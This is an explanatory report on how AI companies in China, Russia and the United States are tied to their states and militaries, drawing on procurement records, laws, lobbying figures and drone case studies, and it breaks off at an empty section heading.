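# How closely AI firms are tied to the state and the military in China, Russia and the United States, and what this does to military AI competition

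## What does it mean for an AI firm to be integrated with a state or its military?

The armed forces of China, Russia and the United States get much of their artificial intelligence (AI) from commercial firms, including search companies, cloud providers, chatbot developers and small specialist suppliers. Integration means the ties through which a state or its military can direct such a firm, buy from it or draw on its technology, and through which the firm can influence the state in return. These ties include shareholdings, contracts, laws and executives with army commissions. Each country relies on a different mix of ties, which affects how easily a firm can refuse to work for its own military and how threatening the firm's work looks to rival states.

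### Why militaries buy AI from civilian firms

During the Second World War, a US federal office managed the development of atomic weapons and radar, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Global Research and Development Landscape* (2021). US defence research fell from 36% of the world's research and development spending in 1960 to 3.1% in 2019. The federal research budget more than doubled in real terms over that period, but other countries' spending grew faster, and US business spending rose to more than fifteen times its 1960 level. Industry now funds roughly three-quarters of American research and development and the federal government less than a fifth, according to War on the Rocks' *Who Pays for America's Research and Development?* (2026).

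The imbalance is sharper in AI. Of the 95 notable models from 2025 in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), companies working alone made 87 and universities working alone made one. The research group Epoch AI picks the models on that list by hand, and the list would miss any model a military laboratory trained in secret. But a secret model that rivalled the commercial ones would need a very large secret data centre, and few public bodies own enough computing power to train a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts companies' share of the world's AI computing power at 80% in 2025, up from 40% in 2019. Epoch AI estimates that five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

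Skilled people and data have collected in the same places, because engineers go where the computers and the salaries are, and companies that serve the public gather text, images and usage records as a by-product. This has left the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which since 2025 has also used the name Department of War) with less bargaining power than it is used to. As the only American buyer of missiles and aircraft carriers, it can dictate terms to the firms that make them. Lauren Dailey, a former Pentagon procurement specialist, said in a 2021 podcast that in Silicon Valley it was "not even an important minority buyer", a remark quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* (2026). Buying commercial technology can be fast, however. A Pentagon official said that the department had integrated a version of Google's Gemini model within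 four days of its commercial release, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), reprinted from The New York Times.

A military can adopt a commercial AI product quickly because AI is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. For example, software that summarises customer complaints can also summarise intercepted messages. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025), a dissertation on Pentagon contracting, treats AI as the standard example of a dual-use technology.

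But this dependence has limits. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) analyses 2,857 AI-related contract awards that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, published in 2023 and 2024. Eleven of the fifteen suppliers with the most awards were state-owned companies or research institutions with defence ties. Much of what the PLA bought, such as autonomous vehicles, logistics systems and virtual-reality platforms, was also very different from a frontier model.

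### Six channels

A state or its armed forces can reach an AI firm's technology in six main ways.

- Ownership. The state holds shares, directly or through funds, or keeps a golden share, a small or symbolic holding that carries a veto over major decisions, as at the Russian search firm Yandex. In China, state investment funds and state-owned shareholders help leading AI developers carry heavy losses, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which investigated jointly with the House's committee on China.
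- Legal duties to assist. A statute can oblige a firm to help whether or not anyone has signed a contract. Chinese AI developers come under the National Intelligence Law, as Fedasiuk points out in *China's AI is spreading fast. Here's how to stop the security risks*, and that law requires organisations to support state intelligence work.
- Personnel and party ties. Executives take up government or military posts, officials move into companies, and a ruling party may keep a branch inside the firm. The US Army has sworn in four technology executives, among them Shyam Sankar of the data-analysis company Palantir and Andrew Bosworth of Meta.
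- Procurement contracts. The military pays and the firm delivers. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO (2025), announced contract awards to several frontier AI companies.
- Shared infrastructure and data. The firm's systems run inside the military's own networks, or the military's data sits on the firm's machines. Eight companies, including Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, have agreed to put their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to the War Department.
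- Use without the firm's consent. Researchers at institutions linked to the PLA built a tool for potential military use on Meta's Llama model, as Dawn's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024) reported from Reuters.

The Llama case was possible because Llama is an open-weight model, meaning that its developer publishes the numerical values the model learned in training, and anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. Meta's licence forbids military use, and the company called any use by the PLA "unauthorized", according to Voice of Nigeria's *Chinese Researchers Develop Military AI Model Using Meta's Llama*. Meta could do little more. RSIS (2025), a Singapore school of international studies, observed of the same case that a licence is hard to enforce once the model is released. Users send no queries back to the developer and need not pay it, so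 the developer cannot cut off their access.

PLA purchasing notices have named models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, but this does not show that either company was involved. Both publish open-weight models, which others can use without the developer's help.

### Control and uptake

Control is a state's power to make a firm do something. Uptake is how much of the firm's technology the armed forces use. A phrase like "close ties" doesn't distinguish between them, but a state can have a lot of control over a firm whose technology its armed forces barely use, or little control over one whose technology they use heavily.

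In early 2026 the Pentagon used a good deal of Anthropic's technology but had little control over the company. Anthropic's Claude models ran on classified networks and inside Maven, a decision-support system, meaning software that gathers and ranks information or options for commanders. Maven helps analyse intelligence and suggests targets for airstrikes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted assurances that the military would not use the models for domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth refused to accept limits from a supplier. Amodei would not drop them, and the Pentagon then declared the company a supply chain risk and banned its products from military use. Officials told the Times that by August other companies' models had replaced Claude on close to 100% of the military systems that once used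 it.

The Pentagon could punish Anthropic and stop using Claude, but neither step got it Claude on the terms it had asked for. The break was also incomplete, since the National Security Agency kept using Anthropic's newer Mythos model on what officials called an "experimental" basis. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) uses the term "supplier boundary control" for the general problem that a vendor's usage policies, software updates or withdrawal can change what a military can do.

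China may be the reverse case. Beijing has legal powers over every AI firm on its territory, yet the awards that McFaul and colleagues could price came to only $535.5 million over two years. China's military spends several hundred billion dollars a year, so these awards make up roughly 0.1 per cent of its spending. However, about a quarter of the notices gave no price, and the dataset contains no classified contracts. An earlier study by the same research centre, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), used 2020 purchasing records to estimate that the PLA probably spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. Even the higher figure is small for a state with such broad powers over its AI firms, but nobody outside China can say how much the classified contracts would add.

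### Influence from firms to the state

Firms also try to influence governments, and the evidence for this in the United States is fairly detailed. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists examined nine AI companies that had recent Pentagon awards or large stakes in companies that did. The nine companies' spending on defence lobbying rose from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade. Between 2022 and 2024, campaign contributions from the companies and their employees to the members of Congress who control Pentagon policy rose by about 60%. The five largest traditional weapons makers still spend far more. Former industry figures also hold senior government posts. Michael Obadal, the under secretary of the Army, came from the autonomous-weapons maker Anduril, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, came from Scale AI.

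These figures measure effort rather than its effect. The chip maker Nvidia offers more direct evidence of effect. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped the company from selling one of the last AI chips it could still offer in China. In July, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Donald Trump in the Oval Office, the president allowed the sales in return for a share of the revenue for the government. The timing suggests that Huang's access influenced the decision, though the revenue share may have too.

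A supplier that is hard to replace can also gain leverage without lobbying. The Pentagon acknowledged this danger when it announced the eight classified-network agreements, promising a design that "prevents AI vendor lock", meaning dependence on one supplier. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, has said that the department relied too heavily on a single AI producer before the dispute with Anthropic.

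### Arms races and the security dilemma

In an arms race, rival states build up their forces in response to one another. A security dilemma can cause an arms race even if no state wants a war. One state acts to make itself safer, others feel less safe, and they respond in kind.

Dual-use technology makes the dilemma worse because outsiders cannot easily tell whether a data centre is commercial or military, and with AI it may be both. The Pentagon presented its agreements with the eight companies as a step towards an "AI-first fighting force" that could meet emerging threats. A planner in Beijing could reasonably see them as adding to American military power. American officials already view Chinese companies this way. In June 2026, the Pentagon put Alibaba, Baidu and the car maker BYD on its 1260H list of "Chinese military companies", Asia Times reported. The listing targeted military-civil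 fusion, China's national strategy of sharing technology, people and production between the civilian economy and the armed forces.

Private companies build AI models, sell them to the public and in many cases update them weekly. CIA Director John Ratcliffe has likened AI's capabilities to "digital nuclear weapons", but only governments held nuclear weapons, and their basic technology has changed little in eighty years. A rival who wants to know how strong the other side is in AI therefore has to judge both how good its companies are and how much of their work its armed forces have access to.

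### What the public record can show

People outside government make that judgement mainly from contract notices, company ownership records and court papers. Anthropic's dispute, for example, moved into open court when the company sued to lift the Pentagon's ban (Fortune, 2026). Classified work and informal pressure don't leave such public records.

Chinese procurement records are more informative than their reputation suggests, but they give a skewed picture of who supplies the military. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* describes the PLA's published requests for proposals as "strikingly explicit" about sensitive cyber and space capabilities. CSET thinks this is probably because the PLA wants to reach commercial vendors outside the traditional defence industry. If that is right, the published record over-represents newcomers, because established suppliers can win work through invitation-only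 or sole-source contracts that never appear in it. The way companies are classified also overstates the newcomers' share. McFaul and colleagues class a company as a nontraditional vendor, meaning a supplier from outside the established defence industry, if it does not itself report state ownership. They concede that many such companies almost certainly have indirect, informal or hidden ties to the state.

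Informal contact is harder still to document. The two House committees reported that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited the Beijing headquarters of the AI developer Zhipu several times. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits pointed to a channel between the unit and the company, but did not say what the visitors discussed, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026).

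The United States has the most open records of the three countries, but they are incomplete. The Pentagon increasingly buys software through "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from the standard contracting rules. It signed about 7,400 of them in 2024, worth $18 billion, and they do not appear in USAspending, the database most people use to look up federal contracts. The department's inspector general found in 2021 and 2022 that the Pentagon did not know how many it had. The United States is still much more transparent than China. In its 2020 index of defence institutions, the anti-corruption group Transparency International put the United States in band C and called its transparency limited. It put China two bands lower, in band E, and described Chinese military procurement as "highly secretive and opaque".

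The uneven evidence distorts comparison in two ways. An American tie leaves more traces than an equally strong Chinese or Russian one, so a simple count of known contracts will make US firms look the most closely tied to the state. Comparisons of state control probably err in the other direction, making Chinese and Russian firms look more obedient than they are. When an American firm refuses its military, the dispute reaches newspapers and courts, whereas a Chinese or Russian firm that quietly stalled would leave almost no evidence for outsiders to find.

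Many of the people who fill these gaps have a stake in the answer. The House committees want tighter restrictions on Chinese models, CSET writes largely for American policymakers, the Pentagon describes its own programmes, and much of what outsiders know about Russian firms comes from analysts in Ukraine.

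## How does China bring AI firms into military work?

Most of the ties that outsiders can document between China's AI firms and its armed forces are commercial. The government pays firms, subsidises them, and has lowered some barriers that kept private companies out of defence contracts. It also has legal powers to demand help, and the Communist Party has branches inside many private companies, but there is little public evidence that Beijing has used either to force an AI firm into military work. Military-civil fusion is the policy that links these instruments.

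### From Deng to Xi

In 1978 Deng Xiaoping began encouraging state-owned arms makers to produce civilian goods, hoping to help the civilian economy and make the arms makers more efficient. Hu Jintao introduced the term "military-civil fusion" in 2007, and officials under him studied how other countries, including the United States, combined civilian and military research. Xi Jinping wanted civilian companies to strengthen the military as well. A party communiqué from early in his rule called for guiding "superior private enterprises" into military research and production. Xi made fusion a national strategy in 2015. Two years later the party's Politburo set up a Central Commission for Military-Civil Fusion Development, with Xi as chair.

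The commission sets the direction, and other bodies do the daily work. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities that do research with the PLA. Provincial and city governments invest in firms and host industrial parks. One park in Beijing's Zhongguancun technology district has "military-civil fusion" in its name and houses a company that advertises that several branches of the PLA use its combat simulations. The PLA runs a procurement website where units post what they want to buy and who won the contracts.

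According to McFaul and colleagues, Beijing wants the PLA to draw on the civilian economy's technology, and it wants civilian bidders to put pressure on an inefficient state defence industry. China had to change its procurement rules to let those bidders in, and McFaul and colleagues judge that a decade of such reforms has had "mixed success". Chinese officials have used the phrase "military-civil fusion" less in public in recent years. The reasons are unclear, but the goals appear unchanged.

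### Subsidies and party branches

The state funds firms both as AI developers and as military suppliers. Leading developers get subsidised computing power as well as the state investment described earlier, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. Companies that register as military suppliers can receive separate subsidies, and military work can have higher margins than civilian sales.

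The drone maker Sichuan Tengden is a military supplier that grew with state money. A former deputy director of a state aircraft design institute, who had helped design the J-10 fighter, founded the company in 2016. The governments of Fujian and Guangxi soon invested heavily in it. Tengden later sold its TB-001 combat drone to the PLA Rocket Force, which has flown it on surveillance missions around Japan and Taiwan. McFaul and colleagues call the sale one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying the PLA with a complete military system. They class Tengden as a nontraditional vendor despite the provincial investments, because it does not itself report state ownership.

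The evidence on DeepSeek is much thinner. The company and its parent, the investment firm High-Flyer, are based in a Hangzhou innovation corridor that the Jamestown Foundation's *China's AI Ambitions* describes as heavily state-subsidised, but this doesn't show that DeepSeek itself received a grant.

Firms are also tied to the party through its branches. The party's constitution requires a branch wherever three or more party members work, and Chinese company law requires firms to let it operate. In a state-owned enterprise, the party committee discusses and decides major matters. In a private firm, the branch has a weaker formal role: it passes on party policy, oversees compliance with the law and organises party members on the staff. This role gives the party information and a voice inside the company, but no formal power to sign a military contract on the company's behalf. Outsiders cannot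 tell how often an informal request from the branch is enough to get the company to sign one.

### What the law requires

Foreign critics most often cite the *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (National People's Congress, 2017). Under Article 7, organisations and citizens must "support, assist and cooperate" with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and must keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies require "necessary support, assistance or cooperation" from any relevant organisation or citizen, in the translation by the legal website China Justice Observer. The law covers military intelligence agencies as well as the police and the Ministry of State Security, so PLA intelligence officers can use these powers.

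Lawyers and China specialists disagree about how much the law compels. Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, reads it broadly, as a shift from defence to offence, from a duty to help catch foreign spies to a duty to help China's own. He also points out that the law punishes people who "obstruct" intelligence work but does not define the word or distinguish it from a failure to assist. If he is right, a company that declined a request could not be sure whether it had broken the law.

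The narrow reading relies on the qualifying phrases "necessary" and "in accordance with the law". In 2018, when Huawei was fighting American restrictions, its lawyers at the Beijing firm Zhong Lun told the US Federal Communications Commission that Chinese law did not empower the government to force manufacturers to plant backdoors or spyware. Donald Clarke, a scholar of Chinese law at George Washington University, replied that the wording matters little if nothing in the Chinese system would stop the authorities from demanding more.

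DigiChina's *Five Important Takeaways From China's Draft Data Security Law* identified another possible limit. Under the draft, authorities must go through "strict approval procedures" before obtaining a company's data for national security or criminal cases. The same article of the draft requires companies to cooperate, and the law that China enacted in 2021 kept both requirements. Approval takes place inside the state, so it could restrain an overeager local bureau but gives a company no grounds for refusing an approved request.

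The statute may also have changed less than its critics suggest. *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*, published by the Government of Canada, describes it as codifying existing practice while adding some significant new principles. This implies that Chinese agencies expected help well before 2017.

An intelligence agency could plausibly use Article 14 of the intelligence law to get a company's data or an engineer's help with a hacking tool, but the article is much harder to read as a power to make Alibaba build a targeting system. The National Security Law of 2015 comes closer to such a power because it lists "necessary support and assistance" to "relevant military organs" among the duties of citizens and organisations, in China Justice Observer's translation. But that wording is no more precise than the intelligence law's. Because Article 7 of the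 intelligence law imposes secrecy, the shortage of published cases is weak evidence that the agencies leave AI firms alone.

### Who wins the PLA's AI contracts

Contracts provide better evidence. McFaul and colleagues studied 2,857 award notices from January 2023 to December 2024, which they found by searching the PLA's published notices by keyword and using language models to pick out the ones about AI. Language models then extracted the price, bidders and winner from each notice, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. They defined AI purchases broadly, counting any that supported AI-enabled or autonomous technology.

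In all, 3,789 organisations bid and 1,560 won at least one contract. The researchers credited a subsidiary's contracts to its parent where the subsidiary named a parent company, then looked more closely at the 338 organisations with two or more contracts.

| Type of supplier | Organisations with two or more awards | Total value of priced contracts | Average priced contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 (72%) | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
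| Research institutions | 55 (16%) | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| State-owned enterprises | 40 (12%) | $242.9 million | $747,340 |

Nontraditional vendors also won the most contracts, 764, against 423 for research institutions. The policy analyst Charles Sun concludes from figures like these, in *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (2026), that private firms "are doing most of the delivering". The spending figures suggest otherwise, because state-owned enterprises, though far fewer in number, received more than twice as much money as nontraditional vendors. China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a state conglomerate that makes radars and military electronics, alone won 90 contracts.

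Only one nontraditional vendor, iFlytek Digital, won as many as 20 contracts, and it has ties to the state through its former parent company. Until 2021 it was a subsidiary of iFlytek, a speech-recognition company that played a key role in government surveillance programmes in Xinjiang and Tibet. iFlytek then reportedly sold its shares, but the new owner's ultimate beneficiaries were iFlytek executives. iFlytek Digital's contracts include ones for a speech-processing and translation system and an "Auxiliary Decision-Support System".

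The study's most hopeful evidence for fusion is a comparison of success rates. Nontraditional vendors and research institutions each won 61% of the contracts they bid for, and state-owned enterprises won 63%. McFaul and colleagues think this challenges the view that state firms face little competition, though they warn that each notice names only the three most competitive bidders. A more serious problem is that the comparison covers only organisations that had already won at least twice. It therefore leaves out the more than 2,200 bidders that never won, which the study does not classify. If private firms find it hard to enter this market, many of those that failed would be in that group.

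China historically reserved most major weapons contracts for state-owned enterprises and usually awarded them without competition. McFaul and colleagues conclude that nontraditional vendors still face high barriers and that state firms are still shielded from competition, especially in major weapons systems. These vendors have made the most progress in small contracts for software and simulators.

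It is also unclear how much of that progress fusion policy explains. CSET's *Harnessed Lightning*, an older study of purchases made in 2020, concluded that the strategy was helping the PLA acquire off-the-shelf technology from private Chinese companies and from abroad. McFaul and colleagues are more cautious. Of the nontraditional vendors in their sample, 73 were founded between 2015 and 2017, just after Xi began opening the defence market. But those were boom years for Chinese technology companies generally, and many of the older vendors have since added AI to their product lists.

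The PLA's purchases grew. The researchers found 1,039 notices for May to December 2023 and 1,249 for the same months of 2024, a rise of about a fifth. The stated value rose by an eighth to $183.2 million. The researchers could not compare the full years because some notices from early 2023 are missing.

Universities outside the defence system take part too. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 15 of the contracts and Tsinghua University seven. In January 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong published a study of automated "kill webs", networks of weapons that adjust to one another during combat at sea. Six days later the PLA announced that the university had won a contract to develop the idea, according to OODA Loop's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*.

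Open notices omit classified work and can be vague about the work they do cover. Northwestern Polytechnical University, for example, won a contract worth almost $700,000 for "the Design and Verification of a Certain Model Algorithm". Award notices also show only that a supplier won, not whether the product was delivered or worked.

### One private supplier: Shanxi 100 Trust

Shanxi 100 Trust Information Technology, a 266-person company in Taiyuan, northern China, won one of the PLA's biggest contracts for tools built on DeepSeek, according to *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025). It is the only wholly private firm in a national framework for replacing foreign computer hardware and software with Chinese products, and it has clearance to work on classified projects. It has sold AI hardware worth tens of millions of renminbi (several million US dollars)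 to the PLA and to organisations such as the state-owned China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation. The company says that Xi has reviewed its products three times.

Sun attributes its success partly to American export controls. These have made Nvidia chips hard to get, so firms that want state contracts build on Huawei's processors instead, as 100 Trust does. This makes them more dependent on computing power that the state favours and gives them a reason to prove their loyalty, for example by taking military work. Sun adds that because anyone can download DeepSeek's models, bidders compete on how quickly they can install and adapt one, which suits a small private company better than a state conglomerate. Cheung and Lau also found that private companies had won most of the PLA's DeepSeek contracts, and they too suggest speed as a reason.

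In February 2026 the procurement department of the PLA's Cyberspace Force announced that 100 Trust had submitted falsified bidding documents, and banned the company, its legal representative and its bidding agent from all military procurement for a year. Sun thinks the pressure to move fast, which favours small firms, also tempts them to overstate what they can do. He therefore argues that contract counts are a poor measure of military capability. It is unclear from Sun's account of the notice which bid was false or whether the company's earlier DeepSeek systems worked, and the company did not answer Reuters' questions about its relationship with the PLA. So even for one of the best-documented private suppliers, outsiders know what the PLA ordered but little about what the company delivered.

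### Notices that name commercial models

DeepSeek became the PLA's most visible commercial model in 2025. Reuters reviewed hundreds of papers, patents and procurement records and found a dozen PLA tenders from that year that indicated use of DeepSeek and one that referred to Alibaba's Qwen (Taipei Times, 2025). The state arms maker Norinco unveiled a military support vehicle that ran on DeepSeek. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, which they estimated would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify the claim.

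In November 2026 two US House committees published later examples in the report of their joint investigation. The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), the press release for the report, describes an inquiry into where Chinese open-weight models come from and how companies around the world acquire them. The report uses Airbnb, DoorDash and the coding-software company Anysphere as its examples of American businesses that deploy Chinese models, as Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, explains. The committees' chairmen, both Republicans, want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work, and evidence of PLA interest helps their case. But procurement notices are fairly hard evidence of what a buyer wanted, whoever collects them. IANS lists five:

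- October 2024: Zhipu's GLM models, to run on a military office network where the PLA could adapt them.
- January 2026: servers for an "intelligent command information system", able to support development work with both Qwen and DeepSeek.
- May 2026: a request for comments on using DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and models from MiniMax to write software and build AI agents. All four had to work on an internal network with no internet connection.
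- 2 July 2026: DeepSeek or Qwen, running locally, to help draft medical records, check their quality and assist clinical decisions.
- 10 July 2026: DeepSeek for a cyber range, a closed environment where personnel practise on computer systems. The model had to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

The July cyber notice is the most alarming of these because it is a request for help with offensive hacking. But the request is for a training facility, and the committees did not identify any live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

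Chinese military researchers disagree about how useful DeepSeek's models are. Cheung and Lau found strong support at the National University of Defense Technology, where researchers value the models' low demand for computing power and think they could help with electronic warfare. Experts at the Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy judged the large R1 model too big for small autonomous vehicles, and found that the more compact V3 reasoned less deeply and sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. Evaluators at defence research institutes noted fluctuating delays and samples too small to support firm conclusions.

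### Why naming a model does not implicate its developer

A PLA unit can get DeepSeek's model without contacting the company. It publishes a notice specifying the model, and integrators such as 100 Trust bid for the work. The winner downloads the published weights, installs them on servers inside a military network and connects them to the unit's own data. DeepSeek may never learn of the project. The May notice required models that work without an internet connection, which fits this arrangement.

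A PLA notice that names Qwen does not show that Alibaba has helped the PLA, just as Airbnb's use of Qwen does not show that Alibaba helps with its customer support. Airbnb told the committees that it runs customised Qwen models on US-based infrastructure for that support, and that it has neither paid a Chinese developer nor signed an agreement with one.

Commentators nevertheless confuse the two. Republic World (2025) cited the Jamestown Foundation, which published Cheung and Lau's study, as showing that DeepSeek had defence contracts worth tens of millions of yuan. In the study, 100 Trust holds the contracts of that size, and they are for hardware. The mistake matters in practice because the article was about a letter in which nine Republican committee chairmen proposed adding DeepSeek to a US government blacklist.

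DeepSeek may still be helping the PLA in ways that notices don't reveal. A US State Department spokesperson told Reuters that the company had "willingly" helped China's armed forces and intelligence agencies and would probably continue to, but gave no evidence. More persuasive signs of cooperation would be a developer's name among the bidders, a paid support agreement, a version of the model the company had trained for a military customer, or engineers on site.

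The visits to Zhipu's headquarters come closer to that kind of evidence. In an annex separate from the procurement records, the committees identified the visitors as people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA Cyberspace Force. The bureau's work is thought to include signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. The most recent visit was in August 2026. The committees have "moderate confidence" that a channel exists between Zhipu and the bureau, but this is hard to assess because IANS, which reported on the annex, does not say how the committees learned of the visits.

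The bureau had an obvious reason to be interested in Zhipu. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American AI developer reported in September that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits by itself, at a level comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anyone can download that model, including the PLA, so if the visits were about Zhipu's technology at all, the bureau probably wanted more than the download, such as technical help or early access to unreleased models. The visits could also have been routine sales meetings, since Zhipu's GLM had appeared in a PLA notice two years before.

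### Chinese denials

Chinese companies generally deny military ties or do not comment on them. After the Pentagon added Alibaba to its 1260H list in June 2026, the company said it was "not a Chinese military company nor part of any military-civil fusion strategy", and Baidu also rejected its listing, according to Global Times' *Alibaba, Baidu reject 'baseless' Pentagon list of military-related firms* (2026). Global Times is a party-run newspaper, but it was quoting statements the companies had sent it. DeepSeek, Norinco and China's defence ministry did not respond when Reuters asked about military uses of AI, and Alibaba did not comment on military use of Qwen.

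The Chinese government has publicly responded to American charges that Chinese firms copied the capabilities of US models, rather than to charges about military work. In September 2026 the commerce ministry called the copying charges groundless and added that China's open-source models were open to companies everywhere, including American ones, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). Because anyone can use these models, the PLA can too.

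Alibaba's denial is consistent with the notices that name Qwen, because the PLA could have used the model without the company's involvement. The denial does not establish whether Alibaba has ever helped an intelligence agency, because Article 7 would require the company to keep any such help secret.

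## How does Russia draw on its AI firms for war?

One of Russia's leading AI developers is a state bank, but much of the AI that the Russian army uses in Ukraine comes from drone makers, some of which began as groups of volunteers in garages. The state picks designs that work at the front and pays for mass production. It also owns electronics makers, funds start-ups and draws on university research. President Vladimir Putin has made "sovereign" AI a national policy, yet Russian developers depend heavily on foreign chips and often on foreign AI models.

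### State companies, funds and universities

Sber, Russia's largest bank, is also "a fully-fledged technology group", according to Firstpost. It showed its own language models and industrial robots at Russia's main AI conference in 2025. The state controls Sber, and in January 2025 Putin told it to expand cooperation with Chinese partners, according to *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research centre. The study draws on Russian policy documents, more than 150 Telegram channels and interviews with Ukrainian soldiers. It treats Sber as central to Russia's AI strategy, but none of its four case studies of military drones involves the bank. The public evidence for Sber's role in policy is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it helps build weapons.

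In February 2026 Putin set up a presidential commission on AI. Its members include the defence minister, the director of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, and representatives of technology companies such as Yandex. The commission deals with language models, computing power, electronic components and energy supply. CSIS expects security institutions and technology companies to oversee large AI projects together as a result. It based this forecast mostly on the list of members, because the commission was only weeks old at the time.

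Rostec, the state defence corporation, mainly contributes hardware. Companies in two of its holdings, Roselectronics and Element, are the main Russian suppliers of microchips, infrared cameras and radar sensors for drones, according to *Russia's AI industry fuels the war*, published in October 2026 by the Ukrainian think tank Kontur. Rostec is also working on drone swarms, groups of drones that coordinate their own attacks. Swarms need models that can make decisions in real time, according to Russia.Post. Kontur has recorded no practical use of Rostec's swarm technology so far.

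State funds and business accelerators pay for start-ups, including military ones. Kontur names Skolkovo, Rusnano and the ERA Technopolis military research park, among others. Universities, some of them civilian, work with defence companies on terrain analysis, computer vision and navigation without satellites.

### Kontur's map of the industry

Kontur identified 106 companies and institutions in Russia's AI industry, sorted them by function into six clusters, and checked which of them Ukraine, the United States, the European Union and Britain had sanctioned. The largest group it counts is 34 developers of AI for drones, ground robots and weapon systems. It also counts 13 developers of computer vision for video surveillance and biometric checks, 12 universities and research institutes, and 11 state funds and accelerators. Most of the remaining 36 are presumably in the other two clusters, electronics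 manufacturers and developers of systems for media monitoring, censorship and cyber operations.

Only about a third of the organisations on Kontur's list develop AI for weapons. Kontur includes many of the others because their work helps the war indirectly. Facial recognition in city cameras, for example, is officially for law enforcement, but Kontur reports that security agencies use it to track men of conscription age.

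Kontur advocates wider sanctions, and a longer list of organisations that serve the war strengthens its case. Its study also gives two different totals for the number of organisations sanctioned by each of several countries, including both 50 and 58 for Ukraine. The study is a useful guide to who works in the industry, but it doesn't measure how much each organisation supplies to the armed forces.

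### From garage to mass production

The Molniya, a cheap attack drone made of foam and plywood, began with small teams of civilian engineers and volunteers. They built early versions in garages, outside the army's formal purchasing system, and worked closely with soldiers at the front. Its use in combat was first reported in May 2024. The government then financed larger-scale production, and a company called Sudoplatov took over supervising it. The drone initially cost about $300. By September 2025, Russian forces were launching about 2,200 of the Molniya-2 version a month, compared with roughly 400 Lancets, an established attack drone that costs around $50,000.

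The Defence Ministry has taken the same approach to training. The entrepreneur Mikhail Filippov founded Project Archangel in 2022, and it grew from a small group of engineers and instructors into a network of drone schools in about 20 cities. In August 2024 the ministry set up its own drone unit and training centre, Rubicon, which it modelled partly on Archangel and staffed partly by absorbing volunteer units. A year later Archangel agreed to help the arms maker Kalashnikov choose independent developers' designs for mass production.

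ZALA Aero, which makes the Lancet attack drone, is an established company with ties to Kalashnikov. It also sells drones to civilian customers. Its IRRA software finds faults in energy infrastructure and spots wildfires. A Lancet operator said in an interview that he could switch on an AI feature called "Ira" for the last part of an attack. CSIS infers from the name that the civilian and military drones run the same software. If so, ZALA can use data and testing from its civilian business to improve the Lancet.

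Kronshtadt, a privately held company that relied on state contracts, did much worse. It promoted AI-controlled swarms from 2021, but CSIS found no evidence that anyone had used them in combat. Ukrainian specialists who examined its Orion drone found none of the advanced onboard computing that such AI usually needs. By August 2025, industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy. CSIS concludes that Russian firms integrate AI best when they sell to both civilian and military customers. Four case studies are weak evidence for such a general claim, and Kronshtadt also suffered from sanctions and the loss of an investor.

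### What the AI does in flight

Both armies jam radio links and satellite navigation, so a drone that needs either can get lost or lose contact with its pilot. Russian developers mostly use AI to keep drones working despite the jamming.

- **Navigation without satellites.** The drone carries stored images of the terrain and compares them with what its camera sees. The V2U, a small attack drone with a warhead of up to 3 kilograms, also uses a laser altimeter to fly low.
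- **Target recognition.** A neural network trained on many images looks for objects such as vehicles in the camera's view. The V2U reportedly uses YOLOv5, a freely available network for detecting objects.
- **Terminal guidance.** On a standard Molniya, the operator picks a target on the screen and locks on. Software then follows that patch of the image and corrects the drone's course, so the attack continues even if jamming cuts the link. The software tracks contrast and movement and cannot tell a tank from a lorry.

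Manufacturers' claims about these functions call for caution. Russia said in 2023 that it had added AI to the Lancet-3, but Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* found no real confirmation beyond promotional videos and Russian media reports. More recently, ZALA has said that Lancets hit fast-moving Ukrainian sea drones, but Ukrainian specialists who watched the footage told CSIS that the flight path looked more like a human pilot's.

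### The drone in Zaporizhzhia

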